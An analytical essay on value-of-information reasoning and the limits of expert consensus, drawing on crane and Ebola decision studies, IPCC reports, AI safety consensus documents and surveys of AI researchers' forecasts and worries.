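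At a workshop in March 2009, experts listed 34 possible explanations, divided points among them and kept the eight with the most points. They then weighted the eight by how strongly they believed each one. The refuge's management team drew up seven strategies, and ten experts predicted how each strategy would turn out if each explanation were true. As in a Delphi study, the experts could revise their predictions after seeing the group's, but they also discussed the predictions face to face. The predictions covered the number of breeding pairs, the young raised per pair, adult survival and body condition. Runge and colleagues combined these into one score between 0 and 1, with about 60% of the weight on the young raised per pair.

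Restoring meadows to provide more food had the best average score, 0.590. Learning the true explanation before choosing would raise the expected score to 0.707, an improvement of about 20%. Almost none of that improvement came from one of the explanations that the experts believed most:

| Explanation | Experts' weight | Best strategy if true | Share of the total value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
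| Black flies drive the birds off their nests | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs | 54% |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | Restore meadows | Under 1% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 32% |
| Biologists remove eggs from nests that only look abandoned | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 8% |

Evidence that the refuge had too little food would only have confirmed the plan to restore meadows. Human disturbance was less than half as likely to be the cause, but it called for a different plan, in which staff would swap the cranes' eggs for captive-laid eggs that were closer to hatching. If disturbance was the cause, swapping eggs would score 0.740 and restoring meadows only 0.363. A 10% chance of gaining 0.377 is worth about 0.038, roughly a third of the total gain of 0.117. If the experts had voted on which explanation most deserved study, they might well have put food shortage second and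 missed the value of investigating disturbance.

The experts' predictions of how many pairs would nest at the refuge also depended on the explanation. But under all eight explanations, they predicted that restoring meadows would produce the most pairs, so a manager who cared only about the number of pairs would gain nothing from further research.

### Ebola models that disagreed about case numbers

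During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, published models projected very different numbers of cases, and people began to question whether the models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, investigated whether the disagreement affected what health officials should do. They ran 37 of the models on the same imaginary population of 10,000 people, ten of whom were infectious at the start. The projections ranged from 184 cases to 9,887.

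Li and colleagues then simulated five measures in every model, assuming that each would change what it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals, where mourners can catch the virus from the dead, worked best in 22 models. Reducing transmission in the community worked best in ten, lowering the death rate among patients in three, reducing transmission in hospitals in two, and getting more patients into hospital in none.

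Identifying the right model before acting would reduce cases by 11% on average. Li and colleagues calculated that learning only the right model's structure, meaning whether it treated hospitals and funerals separately from the rest of the community, would provide 82% of that benefit. Learning only roughly how many cases to expect would provide 12%. The public argument had been mostly about the number of cases. That number helps officials judge how much effort they will need to end an outbreak, but, like the growth of the AI industry in the funder example, it does little to help them choose a measure.

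The models' agreement on funerals is weaker than 22 out of 37 suggests. Seventeen of the models didn't represent funerals or hospitals separately, so Li and colleagues estimated how much each contributed to transmission, using the average of the eight most detailed models for all 17. Action on funerals then came out best in all 17, as expected given that they shared the same estimate. On this point they are more like one model than 17, yet they made up 46% of the total weight. In six of the eight detailed models, reducing community transmission came out best instead.

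The shared estimate probably also lowered the value of knowing the number of cases, because the 17 models would tend to rank the measures the same way whether they projected a small or a large outbreak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have made the comparison less fair, and that differences between the types of model may partly reflect how they simulated the measures. Their main point still seems right, but the 82% and 12% figures are less reliable than they look.

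### Disputed payoffs

Both studies depend heavily on predictions of how well each option would work. In the crane study, the experts predicted that if black flies were the problem, the best response would be to stop removing eggs rather than to kill the flies. Runge and colleagues couldn't tell whether the experts meant this or had become tired or confused. If this one prediction out of 56 was a mistake, and leaving the eggs alone would work no better than killing the flies, human disturbance would become the most valuable thing to investigate. The value of finding out whether black flies were to blame would fall from about 0.063 to 0.015.

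The Ebola results are similarly sensitive. If officials could cut community transmission by 50% while every other measure achieved 30%, cutting community transmission would be the best choice in 32 of the 37 models. Finding out what each measure could achieve in practice might then help officials more than finding the right model. Li and colleagues also left out the cost of each measure.

In principle, the decision-maker can treat a disputed payoff as another unknown, give each possible value a probability, and use the same formulas. In AI safety this is difficult, because nobody has a good way to measure how much a research project reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Experts could all agree that the technique in Project C has a 50% chance of scaling and still disagree about how much good it would do if it scaled. If success were worth 80 instead of 130, the foundation would start with A,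 learning X would be worth 25, and learning Z would be worth only 10. The priorities would reverse even though nobody had changed their mind about X or Z. Surveys that collect only probabilities would miss this kind of disagreement.

### Options that nobody has listed

The formulas compare only the options that someone has thought of. If the foundation had never considered Project B, learning X and Z together would be worth 25, the same as learning Z alone, so a study of X would add nothing. With B on the list, the study adds 12.5. Someone who dismisses a question as irrelevant may have overlooked an option that would make it matter.

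A new option can also make research less valuable. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project that would achieve 110 whatever the answers to X and Z. This is a *robust action*, one that does acceptably well under every answer taken seriously. The foundation should now choose it over C, and learning X becomes worthless, because even a yes would only make A worth 100. Inventing the fourth project would raise the foundation's expected benefit from 70 to 110, more than learning both answers would have. Value-of-information calculations leave out the benefit of research that creates new options unless someone includes the possible invention in the model.

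*Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a graduate student in operations research, describes the method as hard to apply to choosing a career, because listing the options is probably harder than picking one. Choosing a strategy for AI seems at least as open-ended.

The list of explanations may also be incomplete. The crane experts set aside 26 of their 34 explanations, and the true cause could have been one of those or something nobody had suggested. Runge and colleagues think their calculation would understate the value of information if the truth lay far outside the remaining eight, and might overstate it if the truth was a mixture of them. They know of no way to calculate the value of resolving an uncertainty that nobody can describe.

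### Deciders with different values

The value of an answer depends on who is deciding, because U(a, s) does. Suppose Project C involves working inside an AI company, and another foundation refuses to do this on principle. The two foundations agree about every probability and about what each project would achieve. But the second will choose between A and B whether or not the technique scales, so learning Z is worth nothing to it and learning X is worth 25. If an international body gave both foundations the same ranked list of research questions, it would mislead at least one of them.

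People with different values can still make the same choice. The crane experts disagreed about how much weight to give each aim, but restoring meadows was the best choice under uncertainty with every expert's weights. Li and colleagues got the same recommendations when they aimed to reduce deaths instead of cases, because the models had similar death rates for patients in different settings. Before trying to settle an argument about values, a decision-maker can easily check whether it affects the choice by repeating the calculation with other people's weights.

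People may also be unsure what they value. London and Mohseni use the example of an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, stopping to refine one's values in this way has a positive expected benefit. Similarly, a government and a company that disagree about delaying the release of an AI model might learn more by working out what each wants from the delay than by commissioning another forecast. This won't help if they already know exactly what they want and their aims conflict.

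### Answers that arrive too late

Good's theorem applies to free information, and Ahmed and Salow stress that getting free information must take no time and cause no missed opportunities, as well as cost no money. If the foundation must commit its whole budget this year, a study of X with results due in 2030 has no value for that decision.

Waiting for an answer is sometimes possible, but it reduces the benefit of acting. Suppose that each year of delay reduces the benefit of every project by a tenth. An immediate answer to X would let the foundation average 85, but an answer that took three years would let it average only 62, so it would do better to choose C now and get 70. If an answer to Z took one year, the foundation should wait, because it could then average 85.5. Delay is a particular problem for research on AI, because the systems may change before a study of them is finished.

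In an epidemic, the delay leads to more deaths. Li and colleagues estimated that an 11% reduction in the West African outbreak would have meant 3,266 fewer cases and 1,633 fewer deaths, but this assumes that someone could have identified the right model before choosing any measures. Michael Tildesley, a co-author of the study, is quoted in Infection Control Today as warning that officials can't wait before starting to control an outbreak. They can begin with a measure that works fairly well in most of the models and change it as they learn more.

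Late answers are more useful when a decision is easy to revise. The crane refuge's manager could change strategy every year, so an answer that missed one breeding season could still help in the next. Runge and colleagues therefore suggested starting with the strategies from which the manager would learn the most, such as leaving eggs in the nests, even though restoring meadows looked better on the evidence they had. In 2015, six years after the workshop, the cause of the failures was still substantially uncertain.

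## What consensus statements on AI include, omit and achieve

To work out the value of information for its own AI policy, a government would need a list of options, probabilities for the answers to the open questions, and predictions of how each option would turn out. Officials rarely have all this. They are more likely to have a report by a large group of experts, and its contents depend heavily on what its writers had to agree on.

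Suppose that everyone who signs a text can veto any sentence in it. Each extra signatory can then only shorten the text. If each person has a 98% chance of accepting a sentence, independently of the others, its chance of staying in the text is 82% with ten signatories, 45% with forty and 13% with a hundred. Real signatories talk to one another and often have similar training, so the chance probably falls more slowly as signatories are added.

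Drafters can also keep a claim in a consensus statement by making it less precise. If five experts think the sea will rise by at least 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 centimeters respectively, all five can sign "at least 20 centimeters". Adding a sixth expert who would go no higher than "at least 10" lowers the figure to 10, but adding one who expects at least 200 changes nothing. Readers see only the lowest figure and can't tell that some signatories expect a much larger rise.

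Few groups apply a rule this strict. The IPCC comes close in its summaries for policymakers, which government representatives and scientists approve line by line. As Hulme notes, its procedures allow formal minority reports, but participants rarely use them. Observers disagree about whether the process produces the lowest common denominator of scientists' views or the full range of expert opinion. The best-documented case, from the IPCC's 2007 report, mostly supports the lowest-common-denominator view, though not quite for the reason critics first gave.

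### The ice missing from the sea-level range

In its 2007 summary, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus*, excerpted at length in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, explains that this range mainly covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of the ice sheets. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five meters, and fast-flowing ice had already had a significant effect over the previous 15 years.

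The IPCC's summary warned that faster ice flow could increase sea level rise, but said of these effects that there was "no consensus on their magnitude". The resulting range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report, and its upper end was lower, even though scientists had just found that the ice was less stable than they had thought.

Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that such figures become anchored in policymakers' minds. They compared the omission with earlier assessments of the ozone layer. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions and left them out of nearly all their models, but those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole that scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. For the ice sheets, Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have asked experts for individual estimates when the models failed. They also suggested short special reports by small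 groups, perhaps by competing teams.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had worked on the 2007 report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading because the summary did contain the warning about ice flow. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that people often ignore the qualifications attached to a number, and that the public discussion frequently cited 59 centimeters as the maximum without qualification. Both sides seem to be right, since someone who studied the summary would have found the warning, but someone who saw the figure in a newspaper probably wouldn't have.

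It is less clear that a drive for consensus caused the omission. For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer analyzed IPCC documents and interviewed people involved. They found that new observations had undermined the old projections, while changes in the writing teams and chapter organization made it harder to produce new ones. Their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to the conclusions Curry reproduced in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). This finding is fairly credible because Oppenheimer had led the original criticism and had no obvious reason to weaken it.

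The writers responded to their disagreement by leaving the number out, rather than pretending to agree. They could instead have published a range of outcomes and stated how confident they were, as a different IPCC working group did for the ice sheets' long-term contribution. Scientific habits may also have played a part. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) suggest that norms such as restraint and dispassion lead scientists to err "on the side of least drama". If so, changing the drafting rule would remove only part of the bias.

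### Reporting two camps instead of one phrase

Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, found a similar problem in the same IPCC report's treatment of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its preindustrial level. The report gave a "likely" range of 2.0°C to 4.5°C. Socolow took "likely" to mean 66% and split the remaining 34% equally between values above and below the range, which put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 17%. The report didn't give that figure and said only that higher values "cannot be excluded". The phrase reminded Socolow of the risks a company lists in a stock prospectus without taking them seriously.

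Socolow asked Martin Manning, who helped lead the working group, what had happened. Manning explained that some writers considered such high values very unlikely, while others thought nobody could determine the probability. Socolow then examined eleven published estimates of the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. Five were between 3% and 9%, four were between 22% and 28%, and the other two were 14% and 48%. Socolow acknowledges that some of these estimates share assumptions, so the clusters may be less meaningful than they look.

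A government might well spend more on flood defenses at 25% than at 5%, so "cannot be excluded" hides the disagreement that matters most to its decision. Socolow proposed that the next report say openly that some of its writers believed 17% and some believed 5%, and explain why. The writers would then produce a synthesis that included both what everyone accepts and the important disagreements that remain. The IPCC's procedures already told lead authors to record valid views they couldn't reconcile with the consensus, but in an annex that Socolow thought was easy to miss.

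The IPCC has since moved some way in this direction. In its 2013 report, it declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity, explaining that different lines of evidence disagreed. It also warned that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea level well above the likely range. In 2021 it gave a figure for this risk. With very high emissions, sea level would likely rise by about 0.6 to 1 meter by 2100, but the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two meters. That wording is close to the phrase Socolow disliked, but a city can use the two-meter figure to plan a sea wall.

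### Research priorities without a ranking

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) went through a less strict process than line-by-line approval. A committee of eight experts prepared a draft, and more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries then commented on it in writing and in person. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Chinese universities, and officials from several governments. They agreed on three broad areas of research: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they added a fourth, making society more resilient, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

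The drafters avoided many disputes by narrowing the subject. They excluded research on AI policy, so people who want to halt the training of larger models could contribute alongside people who want to speed it up. They also avoided arguing over terms such as "artificial general intelligence" by stating how they would use each one, without claiming their definitions were better than others. These were sensible ways to finish a document, but they also removed many of the questions on which a government's options depend.

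*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". That is an alarming claim for so many people to accept, though they could do so partly because the phrase covers anything from a few months to a decade.

A funder will probably find the lack of a ranking more of a problem than the vagueness. The 2026 edition lists several priorities in each of seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control. A process that relies on participants' comments tends to produce long lists, because people have a reason to complain if their favorite topic is missing, and adding it does little harm to anyone else. Ranking the topics would put some people's favorites near the bottom. A foundation that can afford two projects therefore learns which topics are respectable, but not which ones to leave out.

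There is at least one useful exception. On child safety and sexual abuse images, the 2026 edition describes the science as comparatively mature and the main constraint as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A funder could reasonably conclude that funding adoption would achieve more there than funding basic research. When the evidence is good enough, experts can apparently agree on a claim that helps people choose between two options.

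### Reports whose writers need not all agree

An independent team led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. The report doesn't claim to represent the views of everyone involved, and it makes no policy recommendations.

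Nobody outside the writing team could veto a sentence, so the writers were free to report disagreement. They state that there is "little expert consensus" on how AI will develop by 2030, and present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. By 2030, AI would still need a great deal of human help if progress stalled, and would match or surpass people at cognitive tasks if it accelerated.

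In places the writers do almost exactly what Socolow asked for. They report a pilot study that shows both the size of a disagreement and what might reduce it. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

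The four scenarios are less helpful, because the report describes them all as plausible and gives no probabilities. A minister can use them to check whether a policy would work acceptably in each, which is a good way to look for robust actions. But if one policy works best when progress stalls and another when it accelerates, the minister needs to know how likely each scenario is. The report also doesn't estimate how well any policy would do in each scenario, because it had to stay out of policy.

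A looser rule doesn't guarantee openness about disagreement. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts, describes its content as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel smoothed over disagreements, although its mandate was to document them as well as consensus. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority views. They don't identify any dispute that the panel left out, so it is hard to judge how much readers have missed. Still, it is awkward for readers to know that members reject some of the points without knowing which ones.

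### What two rival camps agree about

In November 2025, a much smaller group looked for common ground between the two best-known rival accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that automate AI research and then improve extremely quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. These five writers then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, so in effect each of the six had a veto.

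They agreed on eleven points. Several concern "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared point | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* team thinks it may stop being normal slightly earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Whether developers can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
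| 3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing tests | How much test scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | The *AI 2027* team agrees, "though only barely" |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more than that it could matter |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
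| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Whether people could safely hand over some decisions later |
| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments must be able to follow developments in AI | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret burst of rapid AI self-improvement would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would be rapid at all |

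The essay is more precise than the larger groups' documents in many respects. It names the tests it has in mind and gives three of its writers' median dates for strong AGI (2030, 2033 and 2035). This precision is roughly what one would expect when six people, rather than a hundred, have to agree on the text. It also helps that the two sides could state their remaining differences under each point instead of covering them with vague wording.

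The writers are much less precise about probability. They all believe that AI will match or exceed experts on most existing tests in the next few years. But for the particular tests they name, they say only that it is "possible" that AI will do so on all of them by 2027 or 2028. Someone who thought this had a 10% chance and someone who thought it had a 90% chance could both sign that statement. They also say that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight through an ordinary website at the end of 2029, which people with quite different expectations could also accept.

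Their policy proposals are firmer. They want governments to require the leading developers to be transparent about their safety measures, they want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons or data centers. Some of these proposals rule out things that a government or company might do. Two groups with such different expectations both find them sensible, which is good evidence that they are robust actions, but not that they are enough. For instance, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI adequately without aligning it. A government that accepted all eleven points would still have to decide which side to believe.

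The idea for the essay came from a two-day workshop that Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended in July 2025. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Because the two sides expect much the same next year, their agreement helps people who have to write next year's policy. But it also makes it harder to find out soon which side is right, since events that both sides predict can't show this.

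The writers therefore end by calling for metrics that would help tell the two futures apart before either arrives, and say they are already working on some. This may be the essay's most useful point for a research funder, because it turns an agreement into a search for informative disagreements. Finding such metrics is difficult, though, because the two sides don't even accept the same cruxes, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Scott Alexander, another member of the *AI 2027* team, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in how organizations and laws adapt. A metric of self-improvement might therefore change one side's views substantially without changing the other's.

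### A shared forecast overtaken in 2026

The six writers also made a joint forecast for early 2029. They expected that the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

The last part was out of date within a year. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that one of its internal Claude models had found the core of a new algorithm without any human input. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Computer scientists had based many results on the assumption that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, which the new algorithm disproves.

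The six didn't limit "science" in their forecast to experiments on the physical world, where an AI can't check its ideas by proof alone. Someone could defend the forecast by arguing that they meant only such experiments, but that would have been a safer prediction than the one they wrote.

Agreement between people who disagree about so much is a weaker reason to trust this forecast than it seems, because rivals can share a mistake, especially if they follow the same evidence. A reader who sees only the agreed sentence also can't tell how close either side came to rejecting it. The *AI 2027* team had more reason to hesitate, since one member's median date for strong AGI was 2030. Giving each side's probability for an AI discovery by 2029 would probably have been more useful than the joint statement, even if both probabilities had turned out to be too low.

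The algorithm, which neither side predicted, does little to settle the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they expect society to change slowly even if AI's abilities advance quickly. The algorithm is clearer evidence against the first OECD scenario, in which AI's abilities remain largely unchanged after 2025.

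### How agreement helps rivals coordinate

People can learn about one another's views from a consensus statement, as well as about AI. The argument against consensus claims largely leaves this out.

Suppose two AI companies are deciding whether to adopt a common safety standard. If both adopt it, each gains 4. A company that keeps its own methods gains 3 whatever the other does, and a company that adopts the standard alone gains nothing. Adopting therefore has the higher expected gain only if the other company is more than 75% likely to adopt too, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. Both companies may believe the standard is good and still not adopt it, because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to. If they publicly endorse the same document, and this raises both estimates to 80%, both should adopt the standard, even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

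This works only when each company prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If a company could gain 5 by ignoring the standard while its rival followed it, it would do better to ignore the standard whatever it expected its rival to do, and a joint statement wouldn't help. The Singapore documents focus on the easier cases. Their contributors compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because an accident anywhere damages confidence in flying. In the 2026 edition, they argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone at "little to no competitive cost". They also recommend research on hardware that would let companies or states prove, without revealing secrets, that they are keeping their commitments, which could help in the harder cases.

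The companies in this example need a statement that both can accept, even if it is dull. A regulator might learn more from a document that concentrated on the questions dividing them, but such a document would do less to convince either company that the other will cooperate.

### Giving governments grounds to act

Consensus has also helped governments reach agreements. Oppenheimer and colleagues, despite their criticism, credit the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, with helping to bring about the United Nations climate convention, and its second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. A government that wants to impose costs on its own industries can cite such a report as evidence that scientists in many countries, including its rivals, accept the danger.

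AI policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A statement of what experts already accept can show that some measures needn't wait. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They point out that even the relatively easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures favored by people worried about superintelligence.

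A clear consensus also makes it harder to use disagreement as an excuse for delay. Hulme quotes a 2009 speech in which Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, accused other politicians of presenting an overwhelming scientific consensus as "little more than an unfolding debate". Opponents of AI regulation could likewise use the dispute between the two camps to argue for delay. Legislators could cite the joint essay as a good reply, at least on transparency and auditing.

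However, a consensus that draws its authority from unanimity is easy to attack. If people believe that good science always produces complete agreement, one credible dissenter is enough to cast doubt on the consensus. Hulme describes the counterargument that courts and parliaments make authoritative decisions without unanimity, and that an official minority report can increase trust by showing that the process was fair. An AI panel could likewise state what most of its members accept, publish the dissents, and recommend action anyway. Critics would find it harder to claim that the panel had hidden disagreement.

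### Whether the public listens

Advocates of consensus statements also hope that the statements will change what the public believes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from experiments on climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues reported in 2015 that Americans raised their estimates of scientific agreement after reading that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change. The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because people who perceived more of it also tended to accept climate change, worry about it and support public action.

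Dan Kahan reanalyzed the data in 2017 and disputed the later steps. People who had read the message gave higher estimates of scientific agreement, but their own beliefs about climate change and their support for action did not differ significantly from those of people who hadn't read it.

A larger test supports a modest version of the original claim. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tried the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected their estimates of the scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but strengthened their own belief in climate change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. It did not directly increase support for public action. Also telling people that most climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

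A similar message about AI might have even less effect. The climate message works by correcting the many people who greatly underestimate how much climate scientists agree. The corresponding figure for AI is the 70% of researchers who want safety research to get more priority, and people who already guess about 70% would learn little from hearing it.

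## What surveys of AI experts show

Survey results can include disagreements that a joint statement would leave out, because respondents don't have to agree on a text. The results still depend on how the organizers word the questions and whom they ask. Since 2023, four surveys of AI experts have produced figures that seem to contradict one another, mostly because the questions and respondents differed.

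Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a broader group that included people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society. The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has produced results since November 2025, and its second monthly survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 expert participants.

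| Survey | When | Respondents | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 15% of those invited |
| University College London | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | 7.6% of those invited |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Only people who let the organizers publish their answers |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Monthly since mid-2025 | About 340 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison | About 80% of the experts in the second survey |

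### How wording moves a forecast

Grace and colleagues asked AI experts when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

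The researchers may have pictured different things when answering the two questions. Before the question about all occupations, they considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named another they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference matters, but the gap was also more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't limited to one sample.

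The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some researchers named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, while others gave its chance by fixed dates. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away, in about 2040, among those who named years, and 34 years away, in about 2057, among those who gave chances. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight to reach 2047, a date that neither format produced on its own. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's few answers and how to combine the curves. A government planning its schools or pensions could justify very different policies with forecasts from the same survey.

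Wording affects the forecasts of extinction less, but the answers are no more consistent. One randomly chosen group gave the 5% median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Describing a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next hundred years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

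These differences explain why Grace and colleagues report a range for the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The share was 38% when researchers divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 51% when they considered loss of control. The finding that a majority gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance is more robust, because it held under all four wordings. Even that finding may depend on the context in which the questions are asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen example odds of rare events.

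These dates are now best read as a record of what researchers believed in 2023. In a similar survey a year earlier, the two 50% points were 2060 and 2164. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part in a later wave in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take several years.

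### Extinction as a probability and as a main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote their own answers, and the researchers sorted 3,718 of them into categories. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

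The 3% figure for existential risk might be higher if it included related worries that O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. These were alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Existential risk is a minority worry even if all of these are included. The total is at most 12%, and could be lower because one answer could belong to up to three categories.

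This result is compatible with the 38% to 51% in the earlier survey. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening and they may feel able to do something about it. Grace and colleagues' respondents may well have thought this way. Of eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, the spread of false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys roughly agree when their questions are similar.

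O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the earlier survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The gap between 2047 and 2116 supports the first criticism. But their own question let each person name only one worry, so the answers can't show how many researchers consider extinction plausible.

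They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones. The 3% is weak support for this, because the number of people who put a worry first doesn't measure how much harm it could do or whether research would help. In the whooping crane study, experts gave human disturbance only a tenth of the weight, but it accounted for about a third of the value of information.

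Respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey disagreed most clearly about whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The researchers deliberately left the term undefined. Respondents who considered it inevitable worried more about existential risk and alignment, and much less about hype, but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A funder therefore can't infer someone's preferred policy from their worries.

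### Who answers

Low response rates are common in surveys of scientists, but they can bias the results. The London survey's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started it. Only 5,318 people finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis used 4,260 of them. People with strong opinions about AI's effects on society may have been more willing to answer the questions without payment.

Grace and colleagues offered $50, described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and found no sign of a large bias. If 70% of the 15% who responded want more priority for safety research, support among everyone invited would fall below half only if fewer than about 46% of the others agreed. That is possible, but it would require a large difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

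Respondents at the Summit on Existential Security were much more strongly selected, since people rarely attend such a meeting unless they already take the risks seriously. The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Even in this group, individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because of the question's wording. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, while another wouldn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

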